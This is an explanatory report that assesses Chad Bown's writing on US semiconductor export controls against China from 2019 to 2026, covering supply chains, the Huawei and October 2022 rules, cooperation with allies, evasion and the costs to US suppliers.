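# Chad Bown on whether US chip export controls work and what they cost

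## Who is Chad Bown, and which chip controls has he written about?

Chad P. Bown is a trade economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a research institute in Washington, DC. Since 2020 he has written repeatedly about US export controls on semiconductors, or chips. An export control is a government rule that bans selling a good, software or know-how abroad, or requires a licence to do so. The United States has used such rules since 2019 to keep chips and chipmaking machines from particular Chinese companies, and later from China more broadly. Bown examines these rules as a trade economist would examine a tariff, asking whether they achieve their purpose and who bears the cost.

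Most of his earlier research dealt with tariffs, antidumping duties and disputes at the World Trade Organization. According to Bown's *Curriculum Vita* (2026), he earned his doctorate at the University of Wisconsin-Madison in 1999, taught at Brandeis University, and worked at the World Bank and, in 2010 and 2011, at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. He joined the Peterson Institute in 2016. He has hosted the podcast *Trade Talks* since August 2017, with the journalist Soumaya Keynes as co-host until 2021. He and Keynes also wrote the book *How to Win a Trade War* (2026).

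Bown took leave from January 2024 to January 2025 to serve as chief economist of the US State Department. His CV lists the title and dates but not his duties. The post is not evidence that he shaped the chip controls, which the Commerce Department writes.

Bown's work on the subject begins with *Export Controls* (May 2020), a paper on the Trump administration's changing export policy. He followed it with a longer history of the industry, *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (December 2020). He then wrote two essays for *Foreign Affairs*: *The Missing Chips* (2021), on US trade policy as a cause of that year's chip shortage, and *The Return of Export Controls* (2023), on the limits of acting without allies. He and Dan Wang, a China specialist at Yale Law School, wrote *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (2024), a survey for economists. He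 returned to export restrictions in journal articles published in 2025 and 2026.

### How an AI chip is made

Much of Bown's argument depends on where chips come from. Nvidia, for example, sells processors for training and running AI models. It is a fabless company, meaning it designs chips and pays another company to make them. Its engineers design the circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which comes mainly from two US companies, Cadence and Synopsys, and from Siemens EDA in Germany.

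The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Bown and Wang cite an industry estimate that TSMC in Taiwan made 92 percent of the world's smallest and fastest chips, and Samsung in South Korea made the other 8 percent. A new factory for such chips costs about $20 billion, much of it for chipmaking equipment.

Five companies dominate the supply of that equipment. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes lithography machines, which use light to print the circuit pattern on a disc of silicon called a wafer. It is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet version, which is needed to produce the most advanced chips. Applied Materials, in California, leads in machines that deposit thin layers of material, Lam Research in machines that etch them away, and KLA in machines that monitor the process. The fifth company is Tokyo Electron, in Japan. The foundry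 also buys specialised chemicals, many of them Japanese. Another company, usually in Asia, cuts the finished wafer into chips, then tests and packages them.

The finished processor may never have been in the United States. Nvidia owns the design and collects the revenue, but the chip can go directly from Taiwan to a customer in China, so a ban on shipments from US soil does not cover it.

In his December 2020 paper, Bown reports that the US chip industry earned more than a fifth of its revenue from sales to Chinese device makers, but that chips shipped from the United States made up only 5 percent of China's chip imports. The second figure is low because customs officials record where a chip comes from rather than who designed it. Bown and Wang call this the "fatal flaw" of the first round of controls.

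The same supply chain also gave US officials leverage over TSMC. The company may be outside US jurisdiction, but its factories depend on US machines and software.

### Two legal tools

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may not receive specified US items without a licence. After the department added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in May 2019, a US chipmaker needed a licence to keep supplying it. Exports to listed companies can continue under such licences. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for Congress, cites a report that officials licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC in the six months from November 2020, when both were on the list or about to join it.

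The foreign direct product rule extends export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. In 2020 the Commerce Department applied the rule to chips for Huawei, so TSMC had to choose between keeping its access to US machines and using them to make chips for Huawei. Shortly before the plan took effect, Bown described it as a bet that companies like TSMC would value US equipment more than Huawei's orders. Its chances depended on whether Japanese or South Korean suppliers could offer a substitute, and on whether their governments would let them.

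### The controls from 2019 to 2026

Bown's papers and the Congressional Research Service cover the main steps up to September 2025, and press reports cover the later ones.

- In May and August 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei and its affiliates, including the chip designer HiSilicon, on the Entity List.
- In May 2020 it extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with US tools, and it added further restrictions in August.
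- In December 2020 it put SMIC on the Entity List.
- On 7 October 2022 it limited China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them, with rules that apply to the whole country as well as to listed companies.
- In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan adopted similar limits on equipment, and in October the United States tightened its own rules to cover chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall just below the 2022 thresholds.
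- In December 2024 the Commerce Department added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need, and put 140 more Chinese organisations on the Entity List.
- In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and in May the Trump administration rescinded it.
- In the spring of 2025 the Trump administration required Nvidia to seek a licence for the H20, a chip modified for the Chinese market, and in August it approved sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.
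- Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, though the entries in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) bear the mark "Approved, not shipped".
- On 16 November 2026 the department issued an interim rule against the use of data centres in third countries to get round the chip controls, as CBS News reported in *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026).

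The November rule took effect three days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). It addresses a gap in shipment bans, which do not stop a Chinese company that may not buy a chip from renting time on one in another country. Kurland (2026) writes in *New Export Controls on Remote Access* that the rule targets China's remote access to advanced computing. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports new licence requirements for five additional countries.

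So Washington was approving AI chips for China and closing off ways for China to get them within the same twelve months. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) presents a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and predicts something in between.

### From 5G to AI

The controls that Bown criticised in 2020 concerned 5G telecommunications equipment. Huawei supplied 27.5 percent of the world's 5G base stations in 2019, behind only Ericsson of Sweden with 30 percent. Bown explains that US officials worried that Chinese law could compel Huawei to hand over data that passed through its equipment, and that poor engineering could leave the networks open to hackers with no link to the Chinese state. The United States had no large producer of its own to subsidise or favour, so it targeted Huawei's supply of chips, though nobody claimed that the chips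 themselves were dangerous. Without them Huawei could not build base stations, and the orders would go to Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung.

By October 2022, the policy had come to target advanced chips. The Congressional Research Service describes the stated intent as restricting China's access to these chips, its ability to make them, and its use of them in computing and AI. The policy reflected a concern that the Chinese government encourages civilian companies to share their technology with the military. The 2022 rules did not restrict Chinese factories that made legacy chips, older types still used in cars, appliances and some weapons.

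The two aims call for different measures of success and allow different alternatives to export controls. A government that distrusts Huawei's base stations can decline to buy them, as the United States, Britain, Australia, France and Sweden decided to do. That option doesn't help against an AI system that China builds for its own army. An export control may therefore be hard to replace for the second aim even if it looks unnecessary for the first.

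The two periods overlap slightly. *Export Controls* opens with a January 2020 licence requirement for AI software used with satellite imagery, and Bown wondered there what such rules might mean for banks, carmakers and film recommendations, though this rule was narrow and covered only software. The listing of SMIC in December 2020 already went beyond companies that sold to Huawei. The October 2022 controls used the same legal instrument as the earlier rules for a different purpose, and Bown and Wang write that the discovery in 2020 of how much foreign factories depend on US equipment was "key" to their design.

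If Bown judges the later controls differently from the earlier ones, he may have changed his mind, or he may be applying the same standard to a different policy.

### The test Bown applies

In the two 2020 papers, Bown takes the security aim as given and asks whether the policy achieves it, and whether a less costly policy would too. He writes in the May paper that he will not assess the security implications of individual technologies or define the national interest, and that his concern is with controls that are badly designed or badly carried out. In the December paper, he supposes that the United States had a legitimate need to protect critical infrastructure, and asks whether the Huawei controls were "the minimum policy required" or whether there were "less costly ways" to do this. He asserts that the first controls of 2019 failed to protect national security, but only asks whether a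 less costly policy would have worked.

Bown does not oppose export controls on principle, as a simple model in *Export Controls* shows. In the model, the United States exports enough chipmaking equipment to affect the world price, and the equipment does harm only when it is sold abroad. Economists call such harm a negative externality, meaning harm to others that the buyer and seller do not take into account. The standard remedy is to target the activity that causes the harm. Here that is exporting, so an export restriction is the "first-best" policy, and if the harm is great enough, the best restriction is a complete ban.

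If there is no threat but the restriction remains, less equipment leaves the United States, so its price rises abroad and falls at home. US chipmakers gain from cheaper machines, but US equipment makers lose more than the chipmakers gain. Abroad, TSMC pays more, and its loss exceeds the gain to equipment makers in Japan or South Korea. The damage grows if chipmakers learn by doing, meaning that their unit costs fall as they produce more. US chipmakers then expand and their unit costs fall, while TSMC contracts and its unit costs rise. A government that cares more about its chipmakers than its equipment makers might want this result. Economists call such a restriction a beggar-thy-neighbour policy because one country shifts costs onto others.

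The same rule can therefore be the best available policy or a disguised attempt to win market share, depending on whether the threat is real. Allies often cannot tell, since the evidence may be secret. Their doubts matter because a control on equipment works only if the other countries that make it join in. If they do not, China buys the machines from them and US companies lose the sale with no security benefit. Bown thought the Trump administration had made allies harder to persuade by invoking national security to justify tariffs on their steel. He also argued that "if everything is about national security, nothing is about national security," because officials have limited resources for intelligence and enforcement and must choose where to use them.

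The test takes the aim as given, so it can rank different ways of reaching a goal but cannot show that the goal is worth the cost. A ruinously expensive control would pass if nothing cheaper worked. The result also depends heavily on how one describes the goal. If the United States wanted only safe 5G networks, then stopping the sale of chips for Huawei's smartphones looks excessive. But Huawei might have used its phone profits to cover losses on base stations, in which case the restriction might have been necessary. Bown raised this possibility as a question and did not settle it.

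## What did Bown object to in the controls of 2019 and 2020?

Bown makes his fullest case against the Huawei controls in the December 2020 paper. He notes that its pages on export controls borrow heavily from his September post for the Peterson Institute, *How Trump's Export Curbs on Semiconductors and Equipment Hurt the US Technology Sector*. *Export Controls* has more on allies and uncertainty.

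### Too broad and too narrow

Huawei used large numbers of chips in two businesses. Its consumer business, which shipped 240 million smartphones in 2019, brought in 54 percent of its revenue, and its telecommunications equipment business brought in 35 percent. US officials feared the telecommunications equipment. But the Entity List covers companies rather than products, so US chipmakers needed a licence to sell chips to Huawei for phones as well as for base stations. Bown called the 2019 controls "potentially" too broad for this reason. If only the base stations were dangerous, blocking phone chips cost US companies sales without making anyone safer.

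Bown also objected that the controls were too narrow, which he thought mattered more to US policymakers. Huawei could still buy chips from Samsung in South Korea, or chips that TSMC made in Taiwan. Bown cites a July 2020 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents US chip companies. It found that a competitive 5G network needs more than 50 critical chip components and that only three might run short outside the United States. Huawei and others were already using or developing alternatives to those three.

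The SIA had publicly opposed the controls and had reason to stress how easily Huawei could replace its members' products, but its finding fits what Huawei was doing at the time. *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (Varas and Varadarajan 2020), by two Boston Consulting Group consultants, reports that Huawei announced in October 2019 that it was making base stations without US components. In its Mate 30 phone, released a month earlier, Huawei had replaced US parts that accounted for about 15 percent of the phone's semiconductor content.

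The Commerce Department in effect conceded that the controls were too narrow when it extended them to foreign factories a year later. Bown's objection that they were also too broad is weaker, because it depends on whether Huawei's phone profits funded its base stations, which he left open.

### What the 5 and 20 percent figures measure

Bown points out that US companies stood to lose sales to Chinese device makers, which provided more than 20 percent of the US chip industry's revenue. He also argues that US companies had no market power over China, because the US supplied just 5 percent of its chip imports.

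The two shares cannot be compared directly. Suppose Qualcomm, a US fabless company, sells a Chinese phone maker a $40 processor that TSMC made in Taiwan. Chinese customs officials record a $40 import from Taiwan and nothing from the United States, while Qualcomm records $40 of revenue. The denominators also differ, since one is everything China imports and the other is everything US chip companies sell.

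Varas and Varadarajan estimate that Chinese device makers bought $109 billion of chips in 2018, of which $49 billion, or about 45 percent, came from US companies. The customs figure of 5 percent shows how little a ban on shipments from US soil could reach, but it greatly understates how much China relied on chips that US companies designed.

Bown's conclusion about market power may still hold for a different reason. Varas and Varadarajan also estimate that established non-US suppliers existed for about 73 percent of Chinese demand. Only 10 to 15 percent of the chips that companies on the Entity List needed were US products with no immediate substitute.

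Keller, Goodrich and Su give a higher figure in *The U.S. Should be Concerned with its Declining Share of Chip Manufacturing*. They put US chip sales to China at $70.5 billion in 2019, or 36 percent of the industry's total. Unlike the 20 percent figure, this includes chips that Chinese factories build into products for foreign brands.

Both revenue figures come from the industry. Keller and her co-authors worked for the SIA, and the SIA commissioned the Boston Consulting Group study, though the consultants take full responsibility for its analysis. Bown calculated the 5 percent himself from Chinese customs data.

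### TSMC's choice and the risk of designing out

The 2020 rules covered the sales that the 2019 rules had missed. They made TSMC and Samsung choose between using US equipment and filling Huawei's orders. The two companies would have found it hard to stop using US tools quickly. Bown cites estimates that three US-based companies supplied 85 percent of the world's design software, and that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA held more than 40 percent of the equipment market. For some types of machine, a single company had more than half of all sales.

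The pressure on Huawei worked, at least at first. According to the Atlantic Council's *The illusion of decoupling the semiconductor industry*, the rules that took effect on 15 September 2020 left Huawei short of chips for its best phones, and its phone prices in China were already rising. In November Huawei announced the sale of its Honor phone brand. Bown concedes that Huawei was implicitly acknowledging that the controls had "some effectiveness".

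However, the damage he describes was to Huawei's phones, while the policy was meant to keep its base stations out of telephone networks. In 2021 Bown conceded that the controls might eventually hurt Huawei's 5G sales enough to protect US security, but he thought it was too early to tell.

His larger worry was that companies would "design out" US technology, replacing US parts, tools or software so that US controls no longer applied to their products. A control that relies on foreign companies' dependence on US equipment gives them a reason to end that dependence. If they succeed, US equipment makers lose customers and the government loses its leverage.

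The equipment makers' trade association, SEMI, gave the same warning in August 2020. It said the May rules had already cost $17 million in sales to companies unrelated to Huawei, and it predicted that foreign customers would call for the "design-out" of US technology. The reported loss was tiny, since a single lithography machine could cost more than $120 million. SEMI was also lobbying for its members, so its statement is better evidence of what they feared than of what had happened.

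Bown's real example of designing out comes from Japan and South Korea. In July 2019, during a dispute over Japan's conduct in the Second World War, Japan announced tighter controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. It supplied more than 90 percent of South Korea's imports of two of them. Japan did not cut off supplies, but South Korea filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization and faced calls to subsidise domestic production. By June 2020, SK Materials, a company in the same business group as the memory chipmaker SK Hynix, was making etching gas and planned to produce photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography.

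The case is useful because the threat was enough to start the search for new suppliers. But it covers chemicals, and one company's progress over one year. Bown says only that South Korea "seemed" to adopt the strategy, and he asks how long it would take to replace US chipmaking equipment and at what cost.

The later record is mixed. US officials relied on the same equipment for the October 2022 controls, so foreign chipmakers evidently still depended on it then. But US equipment makers may have lost market share in China. In Export Compliance Daily's *American Toolmakers Viewed as 'Biggest Losers' in US-China Chip War* (2024), the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that foreign rivals gained share there because they faced fewer restrictions. This is somewhat different from designing out, since the Chinese buyers were switching because US companies could not sell to them.

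### Why he wanted allies involved

If Japan and the Netherlands applied the same controls as the United States, a chipmaker would gain little by replacing US machines with Japanese or Dutch ones. Bown explains in *Export Controls* why such agreement is hard to get. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through COCOM, an informal committee founded in 1950 in which every member had a veto. The European members traded more with the Soviet bloc than the United States did and often wanted fewer restrictions.

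Enforcement was also delicate. In the 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold technology for quieter submarine propellers to the Soviet navy, and Congress wanted to add US sanctions to the penalties the companies' own governments had imposed. The Reagan administration resisted, partly because member countries could leave COCOM if the punishments became too harsh.

Bown doubted that COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, suited the new policy. The arrangement, which had 42 members by 2020, was mainly meant to keep weapons technology from rogue states, but the United States wanted to restrict sales to China. It also requires precise product definitions, which officials would struggle to keep current because the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The United States would therefore have to negotiate separately with each country that made the equipment.

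Congress had recognized this problem in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires the government to propose new controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" to the multilateral bodies. Bown writes that under the act, the government should drop a control if other countries have not adopted it within three years. The text he quotes is weaker, because it lets officials decide whether security justifies keeping a control that other countries have not adopted.

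Bown also feared that companies would delay research and investment until they knew what the rules would be. In February 2020 President Trump tweeted that he did not want national security used as an excuse to block exports, but by late March his administration was again preparing to restrict chipmaking equipment. Bown's evidence comes from work by the economists Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão on uncertainty over import tariffs. Uncertainty over export controls could plausibly have the same effect, but he does not measure it.

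By 2021 Bown was recommending that the US and its allies agree on tighter limits on fewer technologies and set up a joint research fund to make up for some of the lost sales. He also suggested that a policy called Open RAN might be the cheaper way to secure 5G networks that he had asked about earlier. Governments would agree on common standards so that 5G equipment from different makers worked together and no one supplier could dominate. He thought this might work better than trying to destroy Huawei, because another untrustworthy supplier could take Huawei's place.

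### The Phase One deal and the chip shortage

While the Commerce Department was restricting chip sales to China, other US officials were asking China to buy more chips. Under the Phase One trade agreement, which took effect in February 2020, China promised to buy an additional $200 billion of US goods and services over two years, including semiconductors and chipmaking equipment. Bown pointed out that the companies most likely to buy these products were the ones facing restrictions, and judged that the contradiction "seemed unsustainable". The two policies could coexist because unlisted Chinese companies could still buy, but each made the other harder to carry out.

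The controls may have helped China keep its promise for a while. The agreement gave no public target for chips, so Bown estimated one from 2017 exports. Measured against that estimate, Chinese purchases of chips and equipment through October 2020 were ahead of purchases of the other goods in the deal. He attributes this mainly to stockpiling by Chinese companies that expected further restrictions.

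In *Foreign Affairs*, Bown calls the shift in US trade policy one of the "biggest culprits" in the chip shortage of 2021. By May of that year, buyers were waiting 18 weeks for chips, four weeks longer than at the previous peak. He blames hoarding by Chinese buyers, who feared more export controls, and the 25 percent tariff of 2018, which had halved US chip purchases from China by 2020 with no matching increase from elsewhere.

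The tariff seems a weak explanation for a worldwide shortage. It could redirect Chinese chips to other countries, but it did not close the factories that made them. Even before the pandemic, US chip imports from China were "quite small", according to Varas and Varadarajan. The tariff might have made particular chips scarcer for US buyers, but Bown does not show that these were the chips carmakers lacked.

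Hoarding is a more plausible cause of the chip shortage. The Atlantic Council reports that Huawei's stockpiling helped raise exports from Taiwan and South Korea sharply in the summer of 2020, just before factories ran out of capacity. But Huawei's top phones needed advanced chips, and cars mostly use legacy chips. Bown does not say which kinds of chips Chinese buyers hoarded or how many.

Bown's own account of the pandemic explains more of the shortage than trade policy does. Carmakers cut their chip orders in early 2020, and by the time they wanted to restore them, chipmakers were using all their capacity for home electronics. A freeze in Texas, a drought in Taiwan, and an earthquake and a fire in Japan then slowed production. These events explain the timing of the shortage and why car plants stood idle. Trade policy probably made it worse, but Bown doesn't estimate how much, and nothing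 in the essay justifies ranking it among the biggest causes.

### Would it have been better to keep China dependent?

Near the end of the December paper, Bown asks whether the United States should have kept China "dependent" on US chips, and whether such a strategy could have lasted. Under this strategy, US companies would have sold China everything except the most sophisticated chips, while the government withheld chipmaking equipment and design software. The sales would have paid for US research without federal subsidies, and Chinese manufacturers could not have made the smallest and fastest chips themselves.

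The claim about research depends on how the industry sees itself. US chip companies spend 17 to 20 percent of their revenue on research, so losing sales should lead to less research, weaker products and further lost sales. Varas and Varadarajan forecast the result over three to five years under two scenarios. I-Connect007's *New Report Highlights Strength of U.S. Semiconductor Industry and Continued Challenges* gives later figures for 2020, and LaRocca's *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (2026) gives figures for 2025.

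| | US share of world chip sales | US industry research spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 48% | $40 billion |
| Forecast if the existing restrictions continued | 40% | $30–35 billion |
| Forecast if the US banned all chip sales to China | 30% | $16–28 billion |
| 2020 | 47% | $44 billion |
| 2025 | 53.4% | $76.8 billion |

The decline did not happen, and the US share in 2025 was the highest since 1984. This is an imperfect test of the forecast, because the consultants assumed that all sales to listed companies would stop, but officials licensed many of them, and demand for AI chips then grew enormously. Bown's argument depends on research spending rising with sales, which it did. It was about 17 percent of revenue in 2018 and 18 percent in 2025. But the industry found enough sales outside China to keep its lead, though more revenue from China might have paid for even more research.

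Those sales would not necessarily have removed the case for subsidies either. Keller and colleagues wanted government incentives because the US share of world chip manufacturing capacity had fallen from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent. Most of that decline came long before the US restricted sales to Huawei.

The assumption that China would have stayed dependent is more doubtful, because the Chinese government wanted to end its dependence regardless of US policy. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a Chinese roadmap of September 2015 called for domestic products to replace imports in key industries by 2025, with market-share targets for chipmaking equipment. The United States did not restrict chip sales to the Chinese phone maker ZTE until April 2018.

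Chinese companies may have been less eager to switch, since a phone maker that can buy a good US chip has little reason to accept a worse domestic one. Varas and Varadarajan expected unlisted companies to switch only where the risk was low. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, or ITIF (2025), argues that cutting off US suppliers gives Chinese companies a stronger incentive and a larger market, but it supports allied limits on the most advanced equipment, a position close to the one Bown raised in 2020. Continued chip sales might therefore have slowed indigenization, China's replacement of foreign chips and equipment with its own, but would not have stopped it.

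The proposal would also have shifted the policy's costs from US chip designers, which would have kept their Chinese customers, to US equipment and software makers, which would have lost theirs. China would have had a strong incentive to develop its own machines or buy them from Japan and the Netherlands, so the plan needed the help from allies that the Huawei controls had lacked.

The plan might have kept Chinese chip factories behind, but it would have done little about the 5G networks that the original controls were supposed to protect. Huawei could have gone on buying US chips for its base stations, unless those chips counted as the most sophisticated.

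To sustain the arrangement, officials would have had to keep redefining "most sophisticated" as chips improved, while US companies pressed to sell more and security officials pressed to sell less. China would also have known that Washington could stop the sales at any time. South Korea began looking for other suppliers when Japan merely threatened to restrict chemical exports, and China had far more reason to distrust the United States.

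## Does Bown think the controls since October 2022 slow China, and what does the evidence show?

Bown's main assessment of the October 2022 controls is the 2024 survey he wrote with Dan Wang. They judge that catching up in semiconductors is "undeniably more difficult" for China now that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports. They think it plausible that Chinese chip companies will not grow much beyond their current size. But China has an enormous home market and capable scientists, and they write that it "remains to be seen" how well the effort to limit its technology will work. Their sources run only to about early 2024, little more than a year after the controls began.

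China's chip industry was already behind when the controls began. Bown and Wang found that Chinese companies led in no part of the supply chain. Those companies were competitive in packaging and testing, but SMIC was several years behind TSMC, and Chinese suppliers of equipment and design software were weak. Bown and Wang attribute this partly to a late start, since the industry began in earnest only in the late 1990s, and partly to small scale and a shortage of experienced staff. They add that export controls "may hobble" progress further. A gap between Huawei and Nvidia is therefore weak evidence that the controls slow China, unless someone can trace the gap to something the controls withhold.

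Bown and Wang also say the controls could work as designed and still matter less than expected. If demand shifted from high-end chips to the cheaper ones in electric cars and consumer electronics, Chinese companies could beat established producers on volume. Chinese companies were already investing heavily in legacy chips, which the 2022 rules did not restrict. So far, the AI boom has shifted demand toward high-end chips instead.

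### How the controls could speed up indigenization

The mechanism has two parts. First, a Chinese company that loses its US supplier has a reason to buy at home, and its orders bring Chinese chipmakers revenue and practice. Practice can lower costs. Bown and Wang cite a study by the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, which found that the unit cost of memory chips fell 20 percent each time cumulative output doubled.

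The second part concerns chipmakers such as SMIC, which can no longer buy the best foreign machines and so must "work more intensively to break this bottleneck". Bown and Wang describe an incentive here but don't claim that the effort will succeed. A phone maker can switch to a domestic chip in its next model, but building a substitute for a lithography machine that only ASML makes could take many years, however hard the engineers work.

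The usual reply is that China was seeking self-sufficiency anyway. Bown and Wang themselves supply much of the evidence for this. The Chinese government launched its main chip investment fund, the Big Fund, in 2014, and it has raised tens of billions of dollars. The OECD found that government support for SMIC and another chip company, Tsinghua Unigroup, exceeded 30 percent of their annual revenue over five years. In 2015 Tsinghua Unigroup tried to buy Micron, the US memory chipmaker. If China was going to spend this money anyway, the controls only made it less effective.

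That is a good answer to the claim that US controls created China's ambitions, but a weaker one to Bown and Wang, whose argument is mostly about customers. Subsidies can build a chip factory without making phone companies want its chips, and the controls may have created the demand that earlier policy lacked. Bown and Wang do not estimate the size of this effect. They cite earlier work by Wang for the point, so the idea may have been Wang's first.

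CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, a commentary from a Washington research institute, describes a study of earlier US controls, from 2007 to 2019, on technology with both civilian and military uses. The study's researchers concluded that the controls led Chinese technology manufacturers to produce "more high-quality innovations". But Chinese companies could still buy most of the foreign equipment they needed to innovate in those years, so the result may not apply to a policy that withholds that equipment.

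### The 1986 agreement with Japan

Bown and Wang cite the US-Japan Semiconductor Trade Agreement of 1986 as a precedent. Japanese companies had taken much of the US chip market. Under threat of US tariffs, Japan agreed to limit its chip exports to the United States and other countries, and to let US companies supply 20 percent of its own market by 1992. When Japan missed the goals, the United States put tariffs on Japanese computers and televisions.

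The agreement steadied chip prices, as US producers had wanted. US officials had meant it to restrain one competitor, but higher prices also made it profitable for new ones to enter. South Korea's share of US chip imports rose from 6 percent in 1987 to 16 percent in 1999, and Taiwan's doubled to 9 percent in the ten years to 1999. By 2000 Samsung and Hyundai were among the world's ten largest chip companies.

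The analogy is weak on access to technology, which matters most for China. South Korean and Taiwanese companies entered a market with attractive prices, and nobody was trying to keep technology from them. Micron had licensed some of its technology to Samsung in the early 1980s. The 2022 controls may give Chinese chipmakers a protected market, but they also withhold the machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

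The winners from the 1986 agreement were also third countries, whereas Bown and Wang expect China, the target of the current controls, to benefit. A closer parallel would be a Japanese equipment maker that picks up Chinese orders its US rivals are not allowed to fill. It is also unclear how much the 1986 agreement contributed to the winners' gains, because TSMC opened in 1987 with $100 million from the Taiwanese government and a new business model, and Samsung and Hyundai had subsidised credit. The precedent does support the more modest claim that a trade restriction creates openings for companies that policymakers did not have in mind.

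### Why allies matter and what they pay

Bown and Wang repeat Bown's 2020 argument that US export controls fail if foreign companies can supply the same goods. The main foreign suppliers of chipmaking equipment were ASML and Tokyo Electron. The Dutch and Japanese governments did not restrict these companies' exports until 2023, so for some months US companies faced rules that their foreign rivals did not.

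South Korea and Taiwan bear a different cost. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix had each built multi-billion-dollar chip plants in China. A plant that cannot install newer machines falls behind the rest of the industry, and Bown and Wang write that these plants have "dimming long-term prospects". The US CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States, added to the pressure because companies may not use its money to benefit China directly or indirectly. The three companies then had to decide where to build next, and in 2023 Taiwan and South Korea both passed new tax credits to attract the investment home, so their taxpayers are paying for part of the adjustment. Bown and Wang put no figure on the companies' losses.

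China also retaliated in a way that could set the US and South Korea against each other. In May 2023 its internet regulator announced that Micron had failed a security review and barred operators of key infrastructure from buying its chips. The obvious replacements were Samsung and SK Hynix, because the three companies make nearly all of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. The South Korean companies could either profit from China's punishment of a US company or give up the sales out of loyalty to Washington. Bown and Wang say that this "works to drive a wedge" between the interests of the two governments, but they do not say that it succeeded. China retaliated against the Dutch too, by limiting exports of gallium and germanium.

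### Ways round the controls

Bown and Wang mention two limits on enforcement that helped bring about the tighter US rules of October 2023. First, Nvidia and Intel designed chips for China that met the letter of the 2022 rules but apparently not their spirit. This was legal, and a government can respond by changing the threshold. Second, SMIC succeeded in making certain advanced chips. This is harder to address because the company had already been under US controls since the Trump administration.

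Their article does not discuss smuggling, which has since become a large part of the problem. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement of 16 November that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Those figures cover only what officials caught, so they don't show how much got through.

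The statement was mainly about Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In mid-2025 officials asked Nvidia for its sales records, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US agents inspected the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. *The New York Times*, as quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), reported that the Commerce Department's work stopped suddenly. The official statement mentions the handover but not a halt.

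Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026. The company had been investigating his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy, according to Revell, Kazin and Betz (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid investigation*, 2026). The Associated Press identifies her as a former Megaspeed executive but says the details are unclear (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, 2026). Megaspeed says it takes its duties under US export law "extremely seriously". The affair raises questions about how closely the government watched Nvidia's customers, but does not show how many chips, if any, Megaspeed passed to China.

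The interim rule of November 2026 covers the renting of computing power abroad, which needs no smuggling. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company headquartered there. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a processor from 2022, scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over linked sites, and those already above it have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

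The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-based companies. Another provision makes it harder for a foundry to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI processor. Enforcement still depends heavily on what exporters know about the final customer, which already made smuggling hard to prevent.

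### What the controls cost US suppliers

Bown and Wang end their article by urging economists to measure whether industrial policies work and what they cost. In a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, first issued in April 2024, Crosignani, Silva and colleagues measured the costs of export controls. They tracked the customer relationships, share prices, profits, employment and bank loans of US companies whose Chinese customers became subject to controls.

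The suppliers stopped selling to the targeted customers, as the government intended. In the first version of the paper by Crosignani and colleagues, they were also more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. They struggled to find replacement customers in the United States or in friendly countries. Their shares fell by more than general market movements would explain, for a total loss of $130 billion in market value. Their profits, employment and bank lending fell too. *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, puts the average loss at $857 million per supplier, which implies about 150 affected companies.

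The $130 billion covers more than the October 2022 controls. Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls*, the researchers' own summary, includes suppliers affected as early as 2016, before the Huawei case. The figure is also a fall in market value, so it measures what investors expected to lose, and they can be wrong in either direction. The study does not estimate the value of the security benefit, so it cannot show whether the controls were worth the cost.

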